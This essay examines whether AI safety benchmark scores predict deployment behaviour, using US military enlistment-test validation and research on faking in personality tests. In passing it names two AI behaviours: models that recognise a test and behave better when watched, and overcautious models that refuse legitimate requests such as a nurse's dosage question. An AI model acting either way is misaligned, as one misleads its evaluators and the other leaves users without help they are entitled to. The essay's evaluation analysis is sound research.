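# Whether benchmark scores show how an AI system will behave in deployment

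## What it means for a test score to be valid

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before release and publish the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Testers assemble prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model, score the answers, and compare the outcome with an earlier model's or with a threshold. The company then cites the result as evidence that the model is safe enough to release, and regulators have begun to base decisions on such results.

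A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. AdvBench, for example, is a public benchmark of 520 requests for harmful content. If a model refuses all 520, the score records only those refusals. Any conclusion about how the model will behave in deployment, meaning real use by customers or inside an organisation, is an inference. Psychologists have long faced the same problem of inference with the tests that employers and armies use to choose people. They discuss it as a question of validity, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

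### Capability and disposition

A refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge to comply. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), one of several recent papers to distinguish capabilities from dispositions, defines a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A disposition, which much of the AI literature calls a propensity, is what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity. A model may have the knowledge to guide somebody through making a biological weapon and still refuse to do so. The capability would matter if thieves copied that model and trained the refusals out of it, while the disposition would matter for ordinary requests from customers.

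Evidence about a model's capabilities is weak evidence about its propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests in which models under pressure could choose to use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the propensity to behave safely. More capability makes success on a task more likely, but Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a propensity can do harm when it is too strong as well as when it is too weak, so they score it against an "ideal band". For example, a model with too little caution helps criminals, and one with too much refuses to help a nurse with a drug dose. Developers are also less advanced in measuring propensities than capabilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing software, treats the two separately but assesses only one propensity, honesty.

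Industrial psychologists similarly distinguish maximum performance, or what people can do, from typical performance, or what they will do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed in 1988 that people perform at their maximum when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. Klehe and Anderson (2007) tested this in *Working Hard and Working Smart* with 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. Under the maximum condition, the students were more motivated, and their performance correlated less with their level of effort and more with their knowledge and skill. A short, announced test therefore measures ability fairly well but everyday willingness poorly. The parallel with AI is loose, because this was one laboratory task and software does not get bored as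 students do. Still, it suggests that a test of disposition should resemble ordinary use and give no sign that the system is being evaluated.

### Construct, proxy and criterion

Harmlessness is a construct, the quality that testers want to measure. They cannot measure it directly, so they count refusals as a proxy, a measurable substitute. To learn whether the proxy is any good, they check it against a criterion, an outcome such as the number of harmful answers the model gives to customers in its first six months.

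The criterion needs checking too. The psychologist Thorndike wrote in 1949 of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on a large project to validate American military entrance tests, explains that any measure an organisation can collect only approximates this goal. It singles out two faults, criterion contamination, in which the criterion includes things that are not part of the target, and criterion deficiency, in which it leaves out things that are. Grades from a training course can have both faults as a criterion for job performance, since they may reward verbal ability more than the job does and omit the handling of equipment.

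A count of harmful answers in production would have the same faults. If an automatic monitor flags the conversations, the count is contaminated when the monitor flags a novelist's murder scene and deficient when it misses a fraud spread over twenty innocent-looking conversations. The council notes that contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor also correlates with the test score. This would happen if a developer used the same classifier to score the benchmark and to monitor customers. The classifier would miss the same kinds of harmful answers in both places, so the test and the criterion would agree more than they should.

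### Kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) listed four types of validity, namely predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Their paper gave construct validity much of its later importance. Psychologists now mostly treat validity as a single property and the four types as kinds of evidence for it. The terms have since reached AI through work such as *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models.

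Content evidence concerns whether the test items represent all the important aspects of the construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use", a model's skill at acting over many steps through tools such as a browser. If the benchmark counts only how often the model's calls to other software succeed, it covers only the part of that skill that a program can easily score. AdvBench has the same problem when someone presents it as a test of general harmlessness, because complying with requests for harmful content is only one way a model can do harm.

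Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. For example, refusal counts should agree with the verdicts of human experts who spend a week trying to misuse the model. Discriminant evidence shows that the score differs from measures of other constructs. If harmlessness scores rose and fell with reading comprehension across fifty models, a sceptic could reasonably say that the harmlessness test measured reading comprehension.

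Predictive evidence matters most for a decision about release, and it is the hardest to get. In any criterion-oriented study, according to Cronbach and Meehl, the researcher gives the test, obtains an independent criterion measure on the same subjects, and computes the correlation. In a predictive study, the criterion is measured later. For AI, this means scoring models before release, recording how they behave afterwards, and comparing the two. Content evidence can't replace this, because a test can look exactly like the job and still predict behavior on the job badly, for instance when the test-takers behave better when watched.

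### Valid for what?

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American research and professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME) have published jointly since 1966, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, which now prevails among testing professionals, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, a perfect score on AdvBench is good evidence that a model refuses blunt requests like those in the set. It is poor evidence that the model will refuse the same request when a user breaks it into harmless-looking pieces, and no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to comply.

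Some theorists instead treat validity as a property of the instrument. On their account, a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its reading, however people use the number. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, consider the two accounts complementary because causation concerns what validity is, while interpretation concerns how someone could know that a conclusion is sound. Shepard (2016) defends joining interpretation and use on practical grounds, arguing that people design tests with a use in mind and so should validate them for that use. Her argument seems right for decisions about releasing a model, since the developer is always making some specific claim.

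In Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*, which they write as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*. The investigator states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Even inferring performance on further items of the same sort from a score requires three conditions, though weaker versions sometimes suffice. The test items must be independent of the model, so the developer must not have trained it on them. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Broader inferences need further assumptions. For example, ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became the standard test for image classifiers, but progress on it is progress in image classification generally only if results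 on those photographs carry over to other image problems.

Using a score can also make it less valid. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) applies this law, which began as a remark about economic policy, to AI evaluation. Campbell's law is that the more institutions rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity they want to monitor. For example, a developer who trained a model on requests resembling AdvBench until it refused every one would raise its score without necessarily making it less harmful elsewhere.

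### What a correlation permits one to say

The National Research Council uses a hypothetical example to examine how much we can conclude from a predictive study that finds a respectable correlation. In it, 400 people take a test, and an employer later grades their job performance.

| Test score | Unacceptable | Adequate | Above average | Superior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
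| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

The correlation between test scores and performance is .40, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The council says a correlation of this size would not be unusual in practice.

The employer can say a good deal about groups. Among the low scorers, 47% perform unacceptably, compared with 2% of the high scorers. If the employer turned away everyone in the low group, the share of unacceptable workers would fall from about 16% (65 in 400) to 6% (18 in 300). That is a large gain from a moderate correlation, but the employer would also turn away 53 people who would have done the job adequately or better.

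The employer can say much less about any one person. A low scorer is still slightly more likely than not to do acceptable work. A high scorer will probably do acceptable work, but two of the hundred fail, and the score doesn't show which two. A straight-line prediction from the test accounts for 16% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation). On a performance scale of 1 to 4, guessing the overall average for everyone gives a typical error of about 0.79 points, and using the test reduces it only to about 0.73.

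Unlike the employer, a developer deciding whether to release a model has a single candidate, which will do the job millions of times, so even a failure rate far below 2% can produce many failures. The 2% in the table also describes a population whose outcomes the employer knows. An equivalent figure for AI would require a good number of released models with both test scores and reliable records of how they behaved in use.

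### What a clean test leaves open

The model refused all 520 requests. If the developer is right to assume that the requests are a fair sample of real use, that each is an independent trial, and that the scoring is correct, how high could the true failure rate still be?

If the model fails on each trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.57% for 520 trials without a failure. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983.

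A run of 1,000 trials with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, failure rates above about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. The true rate may be zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The same paper compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with a broader one that adds any failure to refuse, and a still broader one that also adds gibberish.

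Testing for common failures takes few trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying the reliability of trained control programs, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 that had already made the general point about demonstrating very small failure probabilities by testing.

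Kaur argues that clean results still have some value. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model, one with half the rate of harm of the other. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean answers multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the multiplier is 0.77, which barely changes the odds. Once the higher rate falls below about 14 per million, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds.

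Kaur's remedy for rare harms is a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones, since enlarging the same kind of test soon becomes impractical. If a team of attackers succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts would give in the 1-in-1,000 case. These percentages are illustrative, and estimating them for a real team would require knowing which models are unsafe, which is the problem of the criterion again.

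All these figures depend on the assumptions made at the start. If the 1,000 prompts are ten prompts paraphrased a hundred ways each, and the model treats all the paraphrases of a prompt alike, there are only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. If customers ask for things that no prompt resembles, the bound does not apply to those requests. It also does not apply if the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it, and a million more trials of the same kind would not fix that.

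## Enlistment tests, training grades and job performance in the US military

Every branch of the US military uses the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) as its main test for deciding who may enlist and which jobs they may do, according to the research office Navy Personnel Research, Studies, and Technology. In the 1980s the battery consisted of ten paper-and-pencil tests. Eight covered arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary, reading, science, electronics, mechanics and car repair, and the other two measured speed at simple sums and at coding words as numbers. Four of these tests make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). The services also combine the tests into composites for different kinds of work. For example, a Marine who wants to repair radios needs a minimum score on an electronics composite.

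### The scoring error

From January 1976 to September 1980, the services used a version of the ASVAB with a mistake in the formula that converted raw scores to the established scale, which inflated the scores of low-ability applicants. The National Research Council reports that about 250,000 people enlisted who would normally have fallen short of the minimum. Maier and Hiatt (1984), in *An Evaluation of Using Job Performance Tests to Validate ASVAB Qualification Standards*, put the figure at about a quarter of all recruits in those years. Congress had ended conscription in 1973, and many people already doubted that an all-volunteer force would attract enough able recruits. Congress's military oversight committees suspected for a while that someone had engineered the error to fill enlistment quotas, though apparently without good reason.

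Congress and the Defense Department wanted to know how well these recruits were doing their jobs, but the department's researchers couldn't tell them. The services had checked the ASVAB and its predecessors mainly against grades in training courses, which were easy to collect and available for almost every recruit. They had little evidence about performance after training and had not systematically checked whether people who did well in training also did well at work.

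The Defense Department first gave the ASVAB to a national sample of people aged 18 to 23. The recruits of 1981 had higher AFQT scores than young Americans in general. That was reassuring about the quality of volunteers, but it compared only test scores. In 1980 an assistant secretary of defense had also asked the services to find out whether they could measure job performance and tie enlistment standards to it. The House and Senate armed services committees endorsed the work, which became the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project.

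### Measuring performance on the job

The project ran for more than a decade and tested over 15,000 troops in their first term of service, across about 30 jobs. Its planners defined job performance as proficiency, or how well a person can do the job. They left out how well the person actually does it from day to day, reasoning that effort and discipline matter in every job and so do not help decide which job a recruit should get. The ASVAB was also not meant to measure motivation.

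The benchmark was a hands-on test in which a soldier carried out real tasks in front of an examiner. For each job, the researchers began with 300 to 400 tasks, chose about 15, and broke each into steps the examiner could score. In the Marine Corps study by Maier and Hiatt, radio repairers had to find the faults in ten circuit boards from a piece of equipment none of them had worked on before. Each board was worth 14 points: 2 for identifying the symptom, 4 for the faulty circuit and 8 for the faulty component.

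Hands-on tests closely resemble the job, but their scores are imperfect measures of performance, partly because examiners differ. Those who tested the Marine mechanics gave many hints until 19 September 1981, when they were told to give fewer. The average score one examiner gave then fell from 75.1 to 71.8, out of a possible 81. To correct for differences between examiners, Maier and Hiatt rescaled the scores so that each examiner's group had the same average and spread. The soldiers also knew that they were taking a test, so the scores reflect maximum performance more than typical performance.

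Another limitation, which the National Research Council regretted, was that the project's tests ranked soldiers against one another and did not measure them against a standard of competence. A ranking is enough to compute a correlation, but it cannot show whether a soldier in the middle of it does the job well enough, which was part of what Congress wanted to know.

### How well the AFQT predicted performance

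AFQT scores correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs for which the project reported results. The correlations ran from .10 to .49, with a median of .26. After a correction for range restriction, they ran from .13 to .67, with a median of .38.

Range restriction arises because researchers can measure job performance only among people who got the job. The minimum score for Marine radio repairers, for instance, excluded the bottom two-thirds of the population. Scores vary less among the people who remain, so they can explain less of the variation in performance. The same would happen in a study of height and success at basketball that included only professional players. The correction estimates what the correlation would have been among all potential recruits, the people the test is meant to screen.

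In the simplest case, where the military selected applicants by their scores on the test itself, the corrected correlation is *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). Here *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those selected. If *u* is 1.5, an observed correlation of .26 becomes .37. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that predictions are equally accurate at every score.

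The actual corrections used more elaborate methods, and their effects varied widely by job. The correlation for Air Force avionic communications specialists rose from .32 to .67, while the one for Navy radiomen fell from .22 to .15. The National Research Council therefore advises researchers to report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations. AI developers have a similar gap in their records if they release only the models that pass their tests, because they have no customer use to compare with the scores of the models that failed.

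A correlation of .38 is close to the .40 in the council's hypothetical example, so it too supports screening large groups but not confident predictions about individual recruits. Screening also harms the people it wrongly turns away. DTAC's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2026) lists the consequences of using a score, including unintended ones, among the five major sources of validity evidence.

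The differences between groups were also large enough to matter in practice. The project pooled the hands-on scores of 7,093 people and sorted them by AFQT category and time in service. Scores rose with experience in every category, but the lowest category, after more than three years of service, still scored slightly below the highest category in its first year.

In the 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with results for both, the ASVAB composite for the relevant kind of work did slightly better than the AFQT, with a median corrected correlation of .50 compared with .46. These figures shouldn't be applied to job performance in general. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a mean observed correlation of only .16 between cognitive ability and overall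 job performance. Overall performance includes more than proficiency at a set of tasks, so a lower correlation isn't surprising.

### How the choice of tasks changes the result

The hands-on score for Marine riflemen combined 15 tasks. Twelve basic infantry tasks counted for 60% of the total, live rifle firing for 25%, and advanced versions of two of the basic tasks for 15%. Job experts set these weights by how important they judged each task to be.

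The ASVAB predicted some tasks much better than others. The General Technical composite, which the Marines used to assign people to the infantry, correlated .51 with land navigation and .38 with a test of tactics, but only .13 with live firing and .02 with throwing hand grenades. Live firing gave less repeatable scores than navigation, which could account for part of the difference between them, but correcting both correlations for this raises them only to about .60 for navigation and .19 for live firing.

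The apparent validity of the ASVAB therefore depends on what the experts think a rifleman's job is. Suppose a test consisted only of navigation and live firing, and scores on the two correlated at .15, as Maier and Hiatt found for similar tasks in their own rifleman test. If navigation counted three times as much as shooting, the ASVAB composite would correlate at (3 × .51 + .13) / √(9 + 1 + 6 × .15), or .50, with the total score. If shooting counted three times as much as navigation, the correlation would be .27, even though the same Marines had taken the same tests and performed in the same way.

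The National Research Council argues that someone has to justify the criterion before using it to judge the test, but it does not recommend changing the Marines' weights. The same applies to a count of an AI model's harmful answers, because a developer has to decide how many rude replies weigh as much as one answer that helps a poisoner. A safety benchmark might predict the count well under one weighting and badly under another.

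### Cheaper measures

Hands-on testing is slow and expensive, so the project also tried out cheaper measures and compared them with it.

| Measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Interview in which the worker explains how to do a task | 3 Air Force | .54 to .81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 15 in three services | .35 to .61 |
| Written test of what the training course taught | 9 Army | .14 to .58 |
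| Ratings of job performance | 9 Army | .18 to .28 |

Measurement error in the tests makes these correlations lower than they would otherwise be. A test's reliability is how closely its scores would match if the same people took it again, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. To estimate the correlation without measurement error, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Among Navy machinist's mates who worked in engine rooms, the written job-knowledge test correlated .43 with the hands-on test. The hands-on test had an estimated reliability of .72, and the council assumed .85 for the written one. The corrected correlation is .43 / √(.72 × .85) = .43 / .78 = .55.

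Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the question. The .55 is an estimate of how closely knowledge and skill correlate, but nobody can take an error-free written test. The council argues that decisions about recruits rest on the scores they actually get, so correcting for errors in the predictor makes a test look more useful than it is. Correcting for errors in the criterion is fairer, since the aim is to predict performance and not one examiner's score on one day. By that reasoning, the Navy's actual written test correlates with hands-on skill at .43 / √.72, or .51. Even a correlation of .55 would make knowledge of a job a far from perfect predictor of the ability to do it.

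Written tests also overstate how well the ASVAB predicts job performance, because people who are good at multiple-choice questions do well on both. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with both measures, the ASVAB composite predicted the job-knowledge test better than it predicted the hands-on test. The choice of measure can also change which part of the ASVAB predicts best. For riflemen, verbal ability predicted job knowledge very slightly better than quantitative and technical ability did, but technical ability was the best predictor of hands-on performance. Someone who validated the ASVAB only against written tests would still find that it works, but might choose the wrong composite for the job.

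### Training grades as a criterion

The scoring error had made training grades look like a poor basis for enlistment standards. Maier and Hiatt, who worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation serving the Navy and Marine Corps, came to view the grades more favourably. They studied three Marine jobs with very different demands. Radio repairers trained for 37 weeks, mechanics for 13 and riflemen for 5. The correlations below are estimates for the whole population of potential recruits.

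| Job | Training grade with hands-on score | ASVAB composite with hands-on score | ASVAB composite with training grade | Existing minimum score | Minimum score from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio repair | .52 | .59 | .75 | 115 | 115 |
| Mechanic | .51 | .56 | .83 | 90 | 95 |
| Rifleman | .39 | .58 | .29 | 80 | 85 |

The main evidence for using training grades is in the last two columns. The existing minimum scores came from the traditional method, which used training grades as the criterion. Maier and Hiatt worked out new minimums using a combination of hands-on and written job tests, and these were almost the same as the existing ones. Each job test had cost about $360,000 to develop, administer and analyse, and Maier and Hiatt expected more thorough work to cost considerably more. They concluded that training grades "may serve as a satisfactory and economical proxy" in many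 skills. They were less hopeful about nontechnical jobs such as rifleman, which might need tests of their own.

This agreement is useful evidence, but it is less independent than it looks. To calculate a minimum score, Maier and Hiatt had to assume what share of the population could do each job satisfactorily (50% for radio repair, 70% for mechanics and 80% for riflemen) and what failure rate the Marines would accept (10%). Different assumptions would have given different minimums. Half of their criterion was also a written test, which gives the ASVAB an advantage. Many records were missing, so the estimates involving training grades for radio repairers came from only 59 people.

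The Air Force reached a much less favourable conclusion about training grades. Laue, Teachout and Harville (1992), in *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance*, compared hands-on tests with cheaper measures for 1,491 airmen in eight jobs. After correction for range restriction, training grades correlated with hands-on scores at between .09 and .68, depending on the job, with a mean of .40. No measure reached the .90 correlation they looked for as a first sign that it could replace hands-on testing, and they found none of the substitutes interchangeable with it. Before any correction, the ASVAB correlated .61 with training grades but only .30 with hands-on performance, so a service that looked only at grades would think its entrance test predicted hands-on skill about twice as well as it did.

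These two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they addressed different questions about the grades. Laue and colleagues asked whether a training grade ranks people as a hands-on test would, and a correlation of .40 or .50 is too low for that. In the Marine data, the ASVAB taken before enlistment predicted hands-on skill better than the course grade did. Maier and Hiatt asked whether the choice of criterion would change the minimum score for entering a job, and for the two technical jobs it hardly did. Laue and colleagues accept that two measures could count as equivalent for making a decision if both led to the same result, and they recommended research on this kind of equivalence.

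The Marine Corps could reasonably use training grades to check its minimum score on the ASVAB, the military's enlistment test, for radio repairers, but not to certify that a particular repairer can fix a radio or to tell Congress how accurately the ASVAB predicts job performance. For riflemen, the grades are doubtful even as a check on the minimum score.

Any of these uses also requires instructors to record grades honestly and in enough detail. By 1984 the services were redesigning their courses around practical tasks, which should have made the training more like the job. But the new courses typically reported only pass or fail, which hides the differences between students that a validation study needs. Maier and Hiatt recommended keeping numerical grades for this reason. Training results were still in use as a criterion in 2005, when *The Relationship Between ASVAB and Training School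 Performance* (Hiatt, 2005) examined them for Marine field radio operators.

### Ability, effort and discipline

Ratings were the weakest substitute for hands-on tests, but they may reflect qualities that those tests leave out, such as effort and discipline. The Army studied these qualities in Project A, its part of the research. The project ran from 1982 to 1989 and continued under another name until 1994. Campbell and Knapp (2010) describe it as personnel research on a scale nobody had attempted before.

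*Project A Validity Results* (McHenry, Hough and colleagues, 1990) reported how two sets of scores, 24 in all, related to soldiers' performance in nine Army jobs. The first set had eleven scores, from the ASVAB and from new tests of spatial ability, reaction time, coordination and similar skills. The second had thirteen, from questionnaires about temperament, background, interests and what the soldier wanted from a job. The Army's researchers gathered about 270 measurements on each soldier, reduced them to five parts of job performance, and tried to predict each part from the 24 scores.

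| Part of performance | How the Army measured it | What predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | Hands-on and written tests | Ability tests did best |
| General soldiering proficiency | Hands-on and written tests | Ability tests did best |
| Effort and leadership | Mainly ratings, with some records | Temperament measures did best |
| Personal discipline | Mainly ratings, with some records | Temperament measures did best |
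| Physical fitness and military bearing | Mainly ratings, with some records | Questionnaires improved on the ASVAB alone |

The new tests improved prediction only slightly where the ASVAB already predicted well. According to the National Research Council, spatial tests raised the correlation with core technical proficiency by .02 and with general soldiering by .03, and the questionnaires added little to either. The ASVAB and the questionnaires together predicted effort, discipline and fitness better than either did alone.

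The ASVAB's link with technical skill also seems to last. Official ASVAB's *Validity Information* gives a correlation of .69 between ASVAB composites and core technical proficiency among soldiers in their second tour of duty. This is far higher than the project's correlations for hands-on tests, but the two are not directly comparable because core technical proficiency includes written tests of job knowledge.

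These results support using ability tests to decide who can learn a technical job, and temperament measures to judge who will work hard and stay out of trouble. This parallels the distinction between capability and disposition in AI systems. The evidence on disposition is weaker, because the Army had no hands-on test of discipline and measured it largely by other people's opinions. The soldiers who filled in the temperament questionnaires had also already enlisted, so they had less reason to fake their answers than applicants who needed a good score to get in.

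## Army personality tests when recruits had reason to fake

Project A's temperament questionnaire was the Assessment of Background and Life Experiences (ABLE). Soldiers rated statements about themselves one at a time on a four-point scale and were scored on six traits. Many personality tests work this way, but somebody who strongly agrees with "I finish what I start" may be diligent or may only want the job.

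ABLE predicted performance as expected when soldiers answered for research only. Once people had a motive to look good, scores rose substantially and validity fell, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), which gives no figure for either change. Drasgow (2020), in *Prediction of performance by non-cognitive traits*, writes that an advisory committee on military testing considered ABLE and a similar questionnaire for screening applicants in the early 1990s. The research results were positive, but the committee advised against using both because applicants could fake them so easily.

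### How much validity faking removes

Faking can change applicants' ranking because some people exaggerate more than others. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the test would predict as well as before. Suppose two applicants would honestly score 60 and 70. If only the first adds 15 points, he overtakes the second, although neither of them has changed. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) describes this reordering and how scores on separate traits also start to rise together. The test then partly measures willingness to exaggerate.

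Even if all applicants exaggerated equally, a pass mark would exclude fewer people than intended. Suppose the Army set one to exclude the lowest-scoring 20% of people who answered honestly, and applicants then raised their scores by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, the same pass mark would exclude only about 9%. The ASVAB scoring error of the 1970s had a similar effect.

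Civilian research gives an idea of how much validity personality tests might lose when employers use them for hiring. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, combined studies of people with little at stake, such as existing employees, and studies of job applicants. In studies with matched samples, average validity was .27 at low stakes and .12 at high stakes, which means the tests explained about 7% of the variation in performance at low stakes and about 1.4% at high stakes. The gap was much smaller in unmatched studies (.17 and .13).

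Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. Depending on the trait, validity was .05 to .08 lower in the motivated samples, or 64% to 72% of its level in the honest samples. Researchers had told people to fake in 55 of the pairs, but validity was also lower in the 25 that used real applicants.

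These averages imply that a test with a validity of .25 among people who have nothing to gain might have a validity of .11 to .19 among applicants. Some tests may lose no validity. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared staff with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same test and performance measure for both, and found no significant difference in validity. Overall, though, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* that validity does decline and that the tests remain useful for prediction.

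A good result at low stakes therefore justifies trying a test on applicants, but an employer cannot infer from it how well the test will work on them or where to set the pass mark. Loy and colleagues advise employers to use such results only for interim decisions until they have data from applicants. That seems right, since the loss varies too much for an employer to subtract a standard amount. The same caution applies to AI models that behave differently when tested.

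### AIM: choosing among four statements

Army researchers responded to the problem with ABLE by changing the format. Their next test, the Assessment of Individual Motivation (AIM), covered the same six traits, but each item contained four statements about different traits, two fairly positive and two fairly negative. The recruit marked one as "most like me" and another as "least like me". Imagine an item with these four:

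- I finish what I start.
- I get on with almost everyone.
- I lose my temper easily.
- I avoid taking charge.

On ABLE, a recruit could claim to be both diligent and friendly, but on the forced-choice test he can pick only one as most like him. If the two sound equally good, wanting to impress the Army does not help him choose. He has the same difficulty picking which of two faults is least like him. He can still lie, but to be sure of benefiting he would need to know which trait the Army values more.

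Forced choice can make recruits hard to compare. If every item distributes the same number of points among the traits, every recruit finishes with the same total. The scores can then show whether a recruit is more diligent than friendly, but not whether he is more diligent than other recruits, which is what the Army needs to know. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. AIM reduces the problem by scoring each statement from 0 to 2, with a middle score for the two that the recruit leaves unmarked, and by using more statements for some traits than for others. White and Young, who developed the test, argued in 1998 that this leaves enough variation to compare one recruit with another.

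In field research, AIM proved much harder to fake than ABLE and predicted attrition (leaving before the end of a first term of service) about as well. The Army then made it part of enlistment for some recruits. The research organisation CNA examined scores from this operational use and concluded that they "seem to predict attrition for some recruits", a more cautious conclusion than the field research had suggested. CNA also found that AIM scores had little relationship with AFQT scores, which suggests that the two tests measure different things. Women scored markedly lower than men on AIM.

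AIM was also unsuited to mass testing. It had a single fixed form, so a recruiter who worked out the best answers could coach every applicant. That form had taken great care to write, and large-scale enlistment testing would need many more forms. The Army also couldn't easily turn AIM into an adaptive test, in which a computer chooses each question based on earlier answers, because nobody had a suitable statistical model for choices among four statements.

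### TAPAS: one pair at a time

The Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) reduced the choice to two statements. Drasgow's consulting firm began developing it for the Army in 2004. More than two million applicants had taken it by 2023, according to *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation* (Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2023).

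Suppose an applicant has to pick which of two statements is "more like me", "I keep working on a hard task after other people stop" or "I stay calm when someone shouts at me". The first concerns achievement and the second even temper, both of which TAPAS measures. The computer pairs statements that the developers have estimated to sound about equally desirable and to describe about equally extreme levels of their traits.

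TAPAS interprets the answer using an ideal-point model, which assumes that people agree most with statements close to their own level of a trait. A fairly calm person may reject "nothing ever upsets me" as too strong. If the applicant, judging each statement on its own, would agree with the first with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, the probability of choosing the first is *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]. If *a* is .8 and *b* is .6, this is .32 / (.32 + .12), or about .73.

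The computer estimates the applicant's traits from his choices. It starts with estimates that are about average for every trait. If he picks the statement about staying calm, it raises its estimate of his even temper, lowers its estimate of his achievement, or does some of both. It then selects another pair from a large pool to improve the estimates.

One answer gives very little information, so later versions of the test use 120 pairs to measure 15 traits within 30 minutes. Simulations suggested that choosing the pairs adaptively gives the same precision as a fixed test nearly twice as long. Adaptive selection also gives each applicant a different test, so a recruiter cannot hand out one answer key.

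### TAPAS with real applicants

The Army first chose TAPAS based on low-stakes testing. Knapp and Heffner (2010), in *Expanded Enlistment Eligibility Metrics (EEEM)*, compared a non-adaptive version of TAPAS with AIM and several other measures among 8,103 new soldiers. They considered how much each measure added to the AFQT, how far its scores differed between groups, how easily people could fake their answers and how long the test took. TAPAS looked best overall, but these soldiers had already enlisted. The Army therefore began giving the adaptive version to applicants in 2009 as an operational trial and followed up those who joined.

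Nye, White and colleagues (2020), in *Examining personality for the selection and classification of soldiers*, used scores from operational testing to predict how well soldiers in five Army jobs would do in training. Drasgow reports the figures below. Each is the increase in the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted combination of scores when TAPAS was added to the ASVAB.

| Outcome | ASVAB alone | Added by TAPAS |
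|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge ("can do") | Predicted it well enough to leave little to add | Small amounts, in some cases |
| Fitness, discipline, training failures and a questionnaire about Army life ("will do") | Generally failed to predict it | .19 to .28 |
| Leaving within 12 months | .04 to .10 | .04 to .13 |

The small improvements in predicting attrition could still matter to the Army. Among soldiers in the bottom fifth on one TAPAS composite, 15% left within a year, compared with 7% of those in the top group, although the correlation was only .09. Drasgow cites an estimate that cutting attrition by a tenth of a percentage point would save the Army more than $4 million a year. But rejecting the whole bottom fifth would have turned away 85 people who lasted the year for every 15 who left.

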